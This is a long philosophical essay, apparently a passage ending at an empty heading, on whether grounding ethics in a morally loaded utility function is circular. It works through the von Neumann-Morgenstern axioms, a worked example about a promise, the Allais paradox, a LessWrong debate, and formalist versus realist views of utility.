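# Is It Circular to Base Ethics on a Utility Function That Already Contains Morality?

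## What a utility function is and what the theorems prove

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to the options that lead to them, giving higher numbers to those that rank higher. Economists use such functions to model what people buy and what risks they take. Decision theorists use them to define rational choice under uncertainty, and some moral philosophers use them to describe what people ought to do. People who describe ethics this way often say that moral values are already part of the function. Someone who thinks it wrong to break promises will rank outcomes with broken promises lower, so those outcomes get lower numbers. When she picks the option with the highest number, she has already taken the wrongness into account. Critics object that this is circular, because a function built from moral judgements can't explain those judgements or give anyone a reason to accept them.

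The strength of the circularity objection depends a lot on where the numbers in a utility function come from, and on exactly what the first theorems about assigning numbers to preferences prove.

### Three things called "utility"

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham defined utility as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". A warm coat has utility in this sense because it benefits the person wearing it. Bentham's principle of utility is that we should approve or disapprove of actions according to their tendency to increase or diminish happiness.

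The philosopher John Broome (1999) explains in *‘Utility’* that the economist W. S. Jevons kept Bentham's definition of "utility" as an object's tendency to produce good, but economists after Jevons began to use the word for the good itself. A person's utility came to mean her own good, or how well things go for her. Economists later also gave the word a technical meaning, the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In this sense, one thing has greater utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it.

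Suppose a father on a sinking boat gives the only life jacket to his child. The jacket has a lot of utility in Bentham's sense. Giving it away sharply reduces the father's utility, if that means his own good. But he prefers the outcome in which the child lives and he drowns, so a function that represents his preferences must assign that outcome the higher number. The theory allows such preferences; as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, they need not be selfish or self-interested.

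In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists shift between using "utility" for a person's good and using it for the number that represents her preferences, and that philosophers now do the same. Economists tend to assume that a thing is better for a person exactly when she prefers it. Some of them hold a theory of wellbeing on which that is true, but Broome suspects that having one word for both things makes the assumption seem safer than it is. One of his examples is the economist John Harsanyi, who asked what "utility" he would derive from a friend's sailboat if he had taken up sailing, plainly meaning benefit. Elsewhere Harsanyi treated utility as the number that economists estimate from choices between gambles. Among philosophers, Broome picks out Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who use "utility" for how well a person's life is going and also assume that it behaves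 like that number. He advises against using "utility" for a person's good at all, since "good" and "wellbeing" were already available.

The theorems concern only the number a utility function assigns to an outcome. The claim that this number also measures how good the outcome is needs a separate argument.

### Why an order is not enough

If a person can compare any two options in a finite set, and her comparisons never run in a circle, we can rank the options from worst to best and assign them any numbers that give better options higher values. If she chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can give the three drinks 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of utility, describes how economists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded in the early twentieth century that utility can be nothing more than such a numbering.

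This is fine until the person has to choose under uncertainty. The standard rule tells her to compare options by their expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

The expected utility rule needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because different numbers that fit the same ranking can lead to different choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry and free 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the rule now favors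 leaving it.

Frank Ramsey found a way to get that information in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Both methods involve asking people about gambles as well as sure things.

### Dana's promise

Dana has promised to meet a friend. On the way she comes across a stranger in pain, whom she could stay and help. Four outcomes matter to her:

- H: she breaks the promise and the stranger is free of a painful night.
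- K: she keeps the promise.
- L: she breaks the promise and the stranger is free of a painful hour.
- N: she breaks the promise and nobody gets any help.

Dana ranks four outcomes from best to worst: H, K, L, N. This gives only their order, so 4, 3, 2, 1 or any other decreasing numbers would represent it. To go beyond order, we first assign 1 to H and 0 to N. These values are arbitrary, like the choice of 0 for water's freezing point and 100 for its boiling point.

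Dana next compares K, for certain, with a gamble between H and N. In practice, she decides how high the chance of sparing the stranger the night must be for her to break her promise and try. She would go and help at a 95% chance of success but keep the promise at 60%, and she reports being indifferent at 80%. At 80%, the gamble has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and since she is indifferent between it and K, K gets 0.8 too. She is also indifferent between L, the certain hour of relief, and a 50% chance of H (otherwise N), so L gets 0.5.

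| Outcome | Gamble between H and N that Dana ranks level with it | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| H | certainty of H | 1 |
| K | 80% H, 20% N | 0.8 |
| L | 50% H, 50% N | 0.5 |
| N | certainty of N | 0 |

We can use these numbers to predict how Dana would choose between options she hasn't been asked to compare. Suppose she could break the promise and have an even chance of H or L. That gamble has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, less than the 0.8 for K, so if the method works she will keep the promise.

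This procedure gets K's number by assuming that Dana already ranks gambles by their expected utility, which looks like assuming what the numbers were supposed to make sense of. *Preference* replies that the procedure applies the rule backwards, from choices to utilities, and that we often measure what we can't observe directly by relying on assumptions about how it relates to what we can. The procedure would be a cheat only if it could never fail, but it would have failed if Dana had preferred K to every gamble between H and N, however favourable the odds, while still ranking H itself above K. There would then have been no percentage to find.

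### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences the method fits. Write A ≿ B if the person ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B if she ranks it strictly higher, and A ∼ B if she ranks the two level. Write {pA, (1 − p)B} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise B. The letters can stand for outcomes or for further lotteries, and the person treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances. There are four conditions:

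- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. She can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Her ranking has no cycles.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then there is a probability p such that B ∼ {pA, (1 − p)C}. Some mixture of the better and the worse option is level with the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≿ B if and only if {pA, (1 − p)C} ≿ {pB, (1 − p)C}. Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking as it was.

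The result in Dana's case depends mainly on independence. She ranks L level with an even gamble between H and N, so independence lets her substitute that gamble for L wherever L occurs. An even chance of H or L then becomes a 75% chance of H and a 25% chance of N. K is level with an 80% chance of H, so it ranks above that gamble. This matches the ranking calculated earlier from utilities, but the derivation doesn't use them.

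Each of the four conditions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* questions whether a person must, as completeness requires, be able to compare a world where two more people learn to read with one where two more people live to sixty. Whether completeness holds depends largely on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose, completeness is almost always satisfied, because a person who faces a choice will end up doing something. If it is a judgement that one option is better, as most philosophers think, she may not have made one. A well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who ranks B above A, C above B and A above C will trade A for B and B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves her where she started with less money. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10, which would violate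 continuity, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

Independence has the most famous counterexample, from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one ticket from a hundred. In the first choice, option 1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on the rest, while option 2 pays $2,400 whatever happens. In the second choice, options 3 and 4 are the same as 1 and 2 except that tickets 35–100 now pay nothing. Many people prefer option 2 to option 1 but option 3 to option 4. Why risk ending up with nothing when $2,400 is certain? In the second choice nothing is certain anyway, so a slightly bigger risk seems worth taking. But no utility function can fit both preferences. The first requires

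0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)

and the second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. People with these preferences may or may not be irrational, which is still a live dispute, but they have no utility function of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern describe, at least as long as the outcomes are just sums of money.

The theorem itself is short. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that, for any lotteries A and B,

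A ≿ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

Broome calls such a function expectational utility. The number it assigns to a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the numbers it assigns to the possible outcomes. Proofs of this type, which show that any ranking that obeys certain axioms has a certain kind of numerical description, are called representation theorems.

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, separates two norms that both sound like "maximise expected utility". The first requires a person to maximise the expectation of the utility function she has. The second requires that there be some function whose expectation she maximises. Only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms. So the theorem shows that if Dana's preferences satisfy the axioms, she can be described as if she were pursuing some quantity, but it doesn't give her a quantity she should pursue.

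Von Neumann and Morgenstern also take the probabilities as given, but two other theorems derive them from preferences. Ramsey started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself and would be equally willing to bet on or against for the same prize. He gave it probability one half, used it to measure her utilities, and then worked out her other probabilities from the bets she was indifferent between. In 1954, Leonard Savage started from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. He counted one event as more likely than another if the person would rather stake a prize on it, and proved that his axioms yield a single probability function along with the utilities.

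### What the numbers leave open

Dana's numbers depend on the decision to put H at 1 and N at 0. Had we put them at 30 and 20 instead, K would have come out at 28 and L at 25, and every comparison between gambles would have stayed the same. In general, if u represents a person's preferences expectationally, then so does any function

v = a·u + b, with a positive,

and no other function does. The reason is visible in the method. Take any function v that represents Dana's preferences expectationally, and choose a and b so that a·u + b agrees with v at H and at N. Dana ranks K level with an 80% chance of H, so both functions must place K four fifths of the way up from N to H, and therefore they agree at K as well. The argument for L is the same with one half. Once two points are in place there is no freedom left.

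Temperature works this way too. The ratio between two readings depends on the scale, since 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, but the ratio between two differences is the same on either scale. In Dana's case, the step from K up to H is two thirds the size of the step from L up to K, both on the first scale (0.2/0.3) and on the scale that runs from 20 to 30 (2/3). The ratio of K to L is 1.6 on the first scale but 28 to 25 on the second, so we can't conclude that K is 1.6 times as good as L for Dana.

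Utility numbers also can't be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people with identical preferences over three holidays and over every gamble between them. The same utility function can represent both people's preferences, even if one would be thrilled with the top choice and the other considers it only the least bad of the three.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Broome quotes, noticed in 1951 that even this much uniqueness depends on a convention. If we square Dana's utilities, we get 1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0. These numbers still describe her preferences, provided we say that she maximises the expected value of their square root. The original scale is more convenient because it lets us describe her as maximising a plain average, but Arrow saw no special ethical significance in that.

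### The ranking came first

Dana ranked the four outcomes and said which gambles she found equal to K and L, and the numbers followed from her answers. Nobody had to look up the utility of keeping a promise to find out what she should prefer. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes representation theorems in general in the same order: they start with a preference relation, put conditions on it, and prove that a function exists. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting utilities are only a convenient description or also represent something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, but on both views the proof derives the numbers from the preferences.

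The proof also doesn't depend on why a person has her preferences. Ben faces the same situation as Dana but doesn't care about promises or his friend's wasted afternoon. He ranks K and N equally because the stranger gets no help in either case, so his utility for K is 0, while Dana's is 0.8. His preferences can satisfy all four axioms too. A third person might give the same answers as Dana because she dreads her friend's temper, and her utility function would be the same as Dana's.

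Dana's own reason is that she thinks breaking a promise is wrong, so her utility function is morally loaded, meaning that its ranking already reflects moral judgements. If she came to think that promises matter less, she would give different answers about the gambles, and K would get a lower number.

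## The circularity objection, premise by premise

### An exchange on LessWrong

In *Morality is not about willpower*, a 2011 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Phil Goetz argued that "your ethics is part of your utility function". He wrote that most people mistakenly think of behaving morally as a struggle against what they want, when most moral choices are as easy as taking a ten-dollar bill over a five. He thought we need only one model of decision-making, which combines values of every type into a single utility.

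Goetz also held that we can construct a utility function to fit a person's behaviour no matter how her brain produces it, so "the utility function is a product of (and predictor of) the behavior". Yet the same post opens with the claim that people will lose weight if their utility function "tells" them to, which makes the function sound like a cause of behaviour. These two descriptions are hard to combine, because if a man eats less because of his utility function, and has that function only because he eats less, we still don't know why he eats less.

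One commenter objected that only preferences that obey the axioms have a utility function, and that Allais had shown that people's preferences don't. Another, Tim Freeman, answered that any behaviour maximises some function, though the function may be ridiculously complex. If a man sneezes at 3:15:03 pm on October 8, 2011, we can say he had a strong preference for sneezing at that moment. Richard Kennaway called this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. He wrote that if we label whatever a system does 1 and whatever it doesn't do 0, we learn nothing about the system and can predict nothing. A rock, for example, would get a utility of 1 for lying there and 0 for leaping into the air.

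Freeman agreed that his example was trivial but denied that every fitted function is like it. He argued that if we give simpler functions more weight from the start, functions like the sneezing one would rank highest only if people behaved at random, but people mostly act for comprehensible purposes. Kennaway thought this needed a mathematical proof. Freeman replied that it was an informal observation about the world, like "I have hands".

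Freeman seems right that simple functions can be informative. If four numbers fit fifty of Dana's choices between gambles, we have learned something, because most sets of four numbers would have failed. It is less clear that we have learned what she wants. A comment on a later LessWrong post, *Consequentialists one way pattern traps*, gives the example of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. A fairly concise function might describe the network as minimising some quantity, but it wouldn't tell us much about what the characters the network simulates want. It is similarly unclear whether experiments that fit utility functions to choices show what the chooser wants.

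Goetz replied that he had brought up utility functions only to make the point that people who behave morally are doing what they want. But he also wanted to say that there are right and wrong answers about what a person should do, given her values, and he thought that any procedure for judging acts moral or immoral computes a utility function. A function fitted to behaviour may not be able to serve all these purposes. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in 1977, in a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. If Dana thinks she ought to keep her promise but is tired of her friend and doesn't go, no single ranking matches both what she does and what she thinks she should do.

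### The argument

Kennaway was complaining about functions that would fit anything. The main circularity objection also applies to a function that fits Dana and would not fit Ben:

1. By definition, Dana's utility function is whatever function represents her preferences, moral ones included.
2. So the function's ranking A above B is nothing more than Dana's preferring A to B.
3. People offer the function to explain or justify Dana's preferring A to B.
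4. Nothing explains or justifies itself.

Therefore the offer fails.

Let A be K, in which Dana keeps her promise, and B be L, in which she breaks it and spares the stranger a painful hour. By premise 2, the function's ranking K above L just is her preferring K to L. Someone who explains the preference by the ranking, as in premise 3, therefore explains the preference by itself, which premise 4 rules out. So the conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4, provided explanation is a relation between facts (or propositions), as *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation* takes it to be. Someone who thinks explanations also depend on how we describe a fact could object to replacing "K ranks higher" with "she prefers K", but would then have to say what the new description adds.

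The inference from premise 1 to premise 2 is weaker. "The culprit is whoever broke the window" picks out a boy, but there is more to the boy than having broken a window. Similarly, "whatever represents her preferences" might pick out some state of Dana's mind, such as how strongly she desires each outcome. Premise 1 would then be true and premise 2 false. Premise 2 follows only if the definition states what the ranking consists in, and the representation theorem can't supply that, because it proves only that a suitable function exists.

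Economists have disagreed about whether preferences come before choices. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, classical models of utility maximisation start with preferences that have a content of their own, such as a liking for whatever gives more pleasure, and choices follow from them. Revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of them. In that theory the circularity arises a step earlier, because "she chose it because she preferred it" only restates the choice.

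Someone who wants to escape the conclusion has to deny at least one premise:

- Denying 1 means building the function from something else, such as Dana's non-moral preferences, and deriving the moral ones from it.
- Denying 2 means accepting realism about utility, the view that utility measures a psychological state that exists apart from the preferences it helps to produce.
- Denying 3 means using the function only to describe Dana's preferences, and looking elsewhere for explanations and reasons.
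- Denying 4 means showing that something can support itself, and that this preference is a case of it.

Formalism about utility is the view that utility is only a numerical description of preferences. A formalist accepts premise 2, so her natural reply is to deny premise 3. The blog post *What is utility?* (2009) comes close to this position. It grants that the modern notion of utility is thin, perhaps even vacuous, because people can hold preferences for any reason, but expresses doubt that the notion is circular in itself. The circularity charge gets stronger when someone uses the notion to explain things.

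Premise 3 also limits the argument to people who explain a preference by the same numbers that record it. If we use Dana's utilities to explain her predicted choice to keep her promise rather than accept an even chance of H or L, we are using her answers about other gambles, together with the independence axiom, to account for a different preference. This may be a poor explanation, but it doesn't use a preference to explain itself.

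Few people will want to deny premise 4. Philosophers heavily contest the possibility of self-explanation, though *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation* notes that they often rely on raw intuition. Even if some facts do explain themselves, Dana's preference for keeping her promise would be a strange candidate, since Ben doesn't share it and she could lose it.

### Four different complaints

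The argument treats explaining and justifying together, and critics also use "circular" for other faults. Suppose a friend asks Dana why she prefers keeping her promise to sparing the stranger an hour of pain, and she answers that keeping it has more utility for her. If that utility consists in the preference, her answer is circular as an explanation, because it uses the preference to explain itself. The friend wanted to know whether Dana takes promises seriously or is just afraid of a quarrel, and the utilities would be the same in either case.

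Suppose the friend asks whether this is a *good* preference to have. Dana cites the numbers again, and when the friend asks why anyone should trust them, she says that the promise matters more. This is a justificatory circle, because she is defending a moral judgement with a function whose only support is that judgement. Ben, whose function puts K at 0, could use the same method to "justify" breaking promises whenever it suits him. An account of Dana's upbringing might remove the explanatory circle but not this one, because we can know exactly how she came to value promises and still wonder whether she is right to.

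A circle can arise from definitions alone, whatever Dana's psychology or reasons. Suppose a theorist defines the right act as the one that maximises a certain function, and defines the function as the one that ranks right acts highest. Dana can keep her promise (K) or stay and give the stranger an hour's relief (L). If K is right, the function ranks K above L, so K maximises it. The same reasoning applies to L if L is right. Both answers satisfy both definitions, so the definitions don't determine what Dana should do.

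Kennaway complained about emptiness. A claim is empty if it fits every possible pattern of choice or judgement. If we allow his 1s and 0s, "Dana maximises some utility function" is true whether she meets her friend, stays with the stranger, or ignores them both. Another commenter on *Morality is not about willpower* imagined someone with infinite utility for whatever he does and zero for everything else. That utility function would technically predict his actions, but nobody could use it.

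A claim can be circular without being empty, or empty without being circular. "Dana prefers K to L because K has more utility for her" is circular if formalism is true, but it isn't empty, because it implies that she prefers K to L. The corresponding claim about Ben is false, since he would rather spare the stranger an hour of pain than keep a promise he doesn't care about. "Whatever Dana does maximises some function" is empty because it would be true however she behaved, but it is circular only if someone offers it as an explanation or a defence of what she does.

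The claim that a person has a utility function can have content and still be circular as an explanation. Suppose we allow only expectational utility functions and describe outcomes only as sums of money. The claim then has content, because it is false of everyone who makes Allais's pair of choices. Kennaway made a related point about the 1s and 0s. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function also assigns numbers to lotteries, so an even chance between an outcome assigned 1 and an outcome assigned 0 has to get 0.5. But these restrictions don't remove the explanatory circle, because even if a person satisfies the axioms, we still got her utility numbers from her preferences.

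### The dormitive virtue and the Euthyphro question

Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) ends with a mock examination in which a candidate doctor is asked why opium makes people sleep. He answers in comic Latin that it contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012) sets out the standard criticism that we explain nothing by attributing a power we can describe only by its result. Pascal made fun of the "opening virtue" of a key and the "attractive virtue" of a hook for the same reason.

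*Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009) quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who describes the doctor's answer as a change of grammar. The doctor replaces a predicate with an abstract noun without changing the thought. "Puts people to sleep" becomes "has a dormitive virtue", much as "Dana prefers K" becomes "K has more utility for Dana".

Peirce adds that he took this for granted until a certain point in his own work, and the joke is a little unfair to the candidate. His answer has some content, because it locates the cause in the opium rather than in the warm bed or the patient's expectations, and a trial with sugar pills could prove it wrong. But he stops there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* goes further with the example of a vase that is fragile because of its crystalline microstructure, which we can describe without mentioning that the vase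 breaks easily. A realist about utility needs something similar for Dana, a state that we could describe without mentioning what she prefers.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro has defined the pious as what all the gods love, but he agrees that they love it because it is pious. Socrates points out that these claims conflict, since the gods' love can't make an act pious if they love it because it is already pious. That holds even if the gods love all and only the pious acts, because a perfect match between two things doesn't show which explains the other.

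Dana's preferences and her utility function match perfectly too. Does K get a higher number than L because she prefers it, or does she prefer it because it has more utility for her? Similarly, is keeping the promise right because it ranks highest, or does it rank highest because it is right? Either answer can be part of a coherent theory, but giving both is circular. In *Circularity*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2020) quotes an alleged example from an 1850 logic treatise. According to the treatise, a Dr. Brown's lectures on virtue explain our approval of actions by their rightness, and then explain their rightness by our approval.

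The comparison with Molière fits if premise 2 is true, because Dana's preference and the function's ranking are then the same fact described in two ways. If premise 2 is false, they are separate facts, and the comparison with Plato fits because we can ask which comes first.

### When a circle is a fault

Norton thinks that people are too afraid of circles, and that anyone who finds one still has to show that it does harm. He calls a circle vicious if it leads to a contradiction. Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that aren't members of themselves is an example, since it is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. In Dana's case, the theorist's two definitions are consistent, but they leave open what she should do. Norton calls this fault indeterminacy.

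Physicists have sometimes handled an indeterminate circle by treating the answer as a convention. Einstein noticed that to compare the times of distant events by light signals, we need to know light's one-way speed, and that to measure this speed we must already be able to compare the times. He concluded that we could stipulate that light takes the same time each way, though Norton leans towards those who disagree. But it would be odd to settle by stipulation whether Dana should leave the stranger in pain, so a theorist who defines rightness in a circle needs some other source of information about which acts are right.

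Norton's example of a harmless circle is radiocarbon dating. We can date an old object from historical evidence or from the carbon-14 left in it. The two methods gave different dates when scientists first compared them, because the scientists had assumed that past carbon-14 levels were the same as today's. They used objects of known age to correct the assumed levels, and now each method can check the other. This is circular, but each method also has evidence of its own, and the early disagreements show that one method's dates can fail the other's check.

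Norton quotes Richard Kirwan's 1807 definition, on which a circle is vicious when one point proves another and the other "is proved solely by the first". By this definition, Dana's function can't support her judgement about this promise if it rests only on that judgement. But suppose she built it from her judgements about many other promises and many other strangers in pain, and then found that it also ranked K above L. The function could have ranked L above K, so the agreement gives her judgement some support, if only from her other judgements. Some philosophers go further and defend even circular definitions as a way to show how concepts connect.

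Whether a circular argument is faulty also depends on what a person uses it for. The logician Richard Whately, whom Norton quotes, held that an argument begs the question if a premise is plainly equivalent to the conclusion or depends on it for its own acceptance. Norton adds that equivalence alone is harmless. Physicists derive two forms of the second law of thermodynamics from each other, and nobody objects, because they are only showing that the two are equivalent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is harmless for the same reason, since it shows that obeying the axioms is equivalent to having a certain kind of function. If Dana used her function to persuade Ben that promises matter, she would be begging the question, because he would have to accept her judgement about promises before he had any reason to accept the function.

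Philosophers of science have a similar argument about laws of nature. On the Humean view, laws are summaries of what happens in the world. Particular events then help explain why a regularity is a law, but scientists also use the law to explain those events. Lange (2023) reports in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature* that Humeans reply that the events explain the law metaphysically, the law explains the events scientifically, and we can't chain these two kinds of explanation into a circle.

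A defender of utility could similarly reply that Dana's preferences explain why she has this function, while the function explains a particular preference in another sense, by showing how it fits with the rest. This is fairly plausible for the even chance of H or L, which we hadn't asked her about. It is much less plausible for her indifference between K and an 80% chance of H, because K's utility of 0.8 just records that one answer, whereas a law covers countless events besides the one it explains.

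## Whether utility explains choices or only records them

Formalists about utility accept the second premise of the circularity argument, that the function ranks K above L only in the sense that Dana prefers K to L. Realists reject it because they think the numbers measure something in her mind that helps produce the preference. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that economists typically treat utilities as mere representations of preferences, and philosophers typically treat them as psychologically real.

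### The causal utility fallacy

In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned readers not to say that a person prefers A to B because A has the higher utility. They thought this was backwards, and that A has the higher utility because the person prefers it. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the mistake the "causal utility fallacy".

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, examines how Binmore applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adam and Eve each choose Dove or Hawk. Each gets 3 if both choose Dove and 2 if both choose Hawk. If they choose differently, the one who chooses Hawk gets 4 and the other gets 1. To fill in Adam's numbers, Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If Adam would choose Hawk, we write a larger number for that outcome than for mutual Dove. Since we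 set the number to match Adam's choice, Binmore thinks it is "nonsense" to say that he chooses Hawk because its number is larger.

Binmore bases utilities directly on choices, as revealed preference theorists do. Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that utilities don't give anyone a reason to choose, but argues that Adam's choices in the game can't define his payoffs. Adam prefers mutual Dove to mutual Hawk, for example, but he never chooses between them, because each outcome also depends on Eve. Asking what he would do if he knew her move means asking about a different situation. So the payoffs have to represent preferences that his choices in the game don't reveal. Lehtinen sees no harm in saying that Adam chooses an outcome because its utility is higher, as long as this only means that he prefers it.

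*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that preferences in economics, as in ordinary talk, are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. If that's right, "Dana went to meet her friend because doing so had more utility for her" can explain her choice. It rules out her having gone by mistake, or because she hadn't noticed the stranger. But if utility is only a record of preference, it doesn't explain why she prefers to meet her friend. So someone can believe that preferences are real states that cause choices and still explain those preferences in a circle, if she treats utility as only a record of them.

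A formalist might settle for a more modest kind of explanation, in which we explain a choice by showing how it fits into a pattern. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, quotes an early version of this idea from the economist I. M. D. Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain, even though the mapmaker had nothing to go on except the terrain. A walker can use a map to find out what is behind the next hill, but not why there is a hill.

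### What realism changes

According to a realist, Dana prefers K to L because her desire to keep her word is stronger than her desire to spare the stranger an hour of pain. Dana could have these desires without the preference. She might never have compared them, or she might be so tired that she forms her preference on some other basis. So the realist who explains the preference by the desires isn't explaining it in terms of itself, and the circularity argument fails at its second premise.

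We might still have to learn about Dana's desires from her preferences, but this isn't circular. A doctor can infer an infection from a patient's fever and then explain the fever by the infection. The fever is evidence of the infection but doesn't cause it. The doctor can also test the patient's blood. If fevers were the only evidence anyone ever had of infections, "he has an infection" would tell us little more than that something is causing his fever, which is close to the candidate doctor's answer about opium. Realism about utility avoids the circle, but realists need some evidence that the state they describe exists.

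### Can a theorem reveal a state of mind?

Representation theorems might seem to provide this evidence already. If Dana's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function fits them and is unique apart from its scale, so it could be taken to describe her desires.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reply that representing a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller doesn't make it one. Their second example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe and acts on it. Since his preferences haven't changed, the theorem yields the same utilities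 that accurately described his desires before the blow, even though they are now badly wrong.

Someone could object that nobody could be in such a state, because a person's preferences can't differ so completely from their desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is a psychological assumption the theorem doesn't contain. They argue that any such assumption is either empirical, in which case we have no good evidence for it, or true by definition, in which case it no longer concerns the desires we were interested in.

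The boldest empirical assumption is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their desires. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although they would save $10 either way. People also give in to temptations that they know are bad for them. We can always say that the shopper loves a bargain on groceries, or that temptation briefly changed what a person wanted most. But if we count every impulse, habit and bias as part of utility, Meacham and Weisberg write, utility is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", which would take us back to formalism.

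A weaker assumption is that the numbers are approximately right. Scientists often use approximate models, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that psychologists have rival models, such as prospect theory, which are no more complicated in kind and predict people's choices better. A still weaker claim is that the numbers would describe people's desires if their preferences satisfied the axioms. This avoids the contrary evidence because it concerns only hypothetical people. But those people might weigh their desires by a quite different rule and still have preferences that satisfy the axioms.

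The alternative is to define a person's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem yields. A definition can't be refuted, but most people violate the axioms, so under this one they have no utilities. Anyone who does have utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so there's no point in advising her to do so.

These arguments are convincing against the attempt to get desires out of a theorem, but they don't show that desires have no strengths. Meacham and Weisberg favour treating utility as a theoretical notion derived from the everyday idea of desire, and leaving psychologists to find out whether it is a good one. Dana may well want to keep her promise more than she wants to help, but we can't prove it from four axioms and her answers about gambles.

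### Describing people and advising them

Okasha argues that how we should interpret utility depends on what we use it for. If we want to describe how people make decisions, he thinks it's better to treat utilities as real mental states. But if we want to say how people ought to decide, he thinks we need the behavioural interpretation, on which utilities only represent preferences.

The second half of this has some merit. Suppose utility is the strength of Dana's desires. How strong her desires are doesn't explain why she should maximise the probability-weighted average of utility rather than play safe and avoid the outcome she wants least. If utility only represents her preferences, she doesn't need an explanation, because maximising expected utility just means having preferences that fit together as the axioms require.

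But this makes the advice rather weak. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, whose strongest desire by far is to drink the glass of old whisky in front of him. If the advice only requires that his preferences can be represented as maximising utility, he can pour the whisky down the sink, as long as all his preferences match those of some possible puritan. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* makes the related argument that if preferences are whatever choices reveal, decision theory can't restrict what a person does in a new situation. Dana's numbers do restrict how she may rank new gambles between H, K, L and N, but they don't help her decide what to do if she comes across a lost child.

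Thoma disagrees with the first half of Okasha's view. She thinks that even someone who wants psychological explanations should treat preferences in decision theory as patterns of choice. In her example, she drinks coffee at breakfast one day and tea the next, though both are available each day. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. This is a good explanation, and it uses simple desires, for a taste and for calm.

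A decision theorist can't model the two mornings as choices between "coffee" and "tea", because then Thoma's preferences look inconsistent. He has to specify whether there is a meeting that day, and probably also how good the tea is and whether the milk is running out. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to such detailed outcomes before they choose. If they do, their simple desires explain those attitudes, and so still explain the choices. If preferences are only patterns of choice, the theorist can use the detailed model to find out which features of a situation matter to a person without claiming that she has all those preferences in her head. He can also apply it to people who choose out of habit, and even to rats and pigeons.

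A realist could answer that a detailed preference doesn't have to be conscious. Thoma discusses philosophers who count anything as a preference if it plays the right part in producing behaviour, whatever it is made of. She replies that detailed preferences don't play the part that desires play in everyday explanations, so we have little reason to call them desires. This seems right about Dana. Her belief that it is wrong to break promises explains why she prefers K to L, and would help to explain what she does in many other situations. But that belief is about promises in general, while K is an outcome in which she keeps this promise and this stranger gets no help. K's utility of 0.8 is at best a result of her belief about promises together with other things she cares about.

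### What would count as independent evidence

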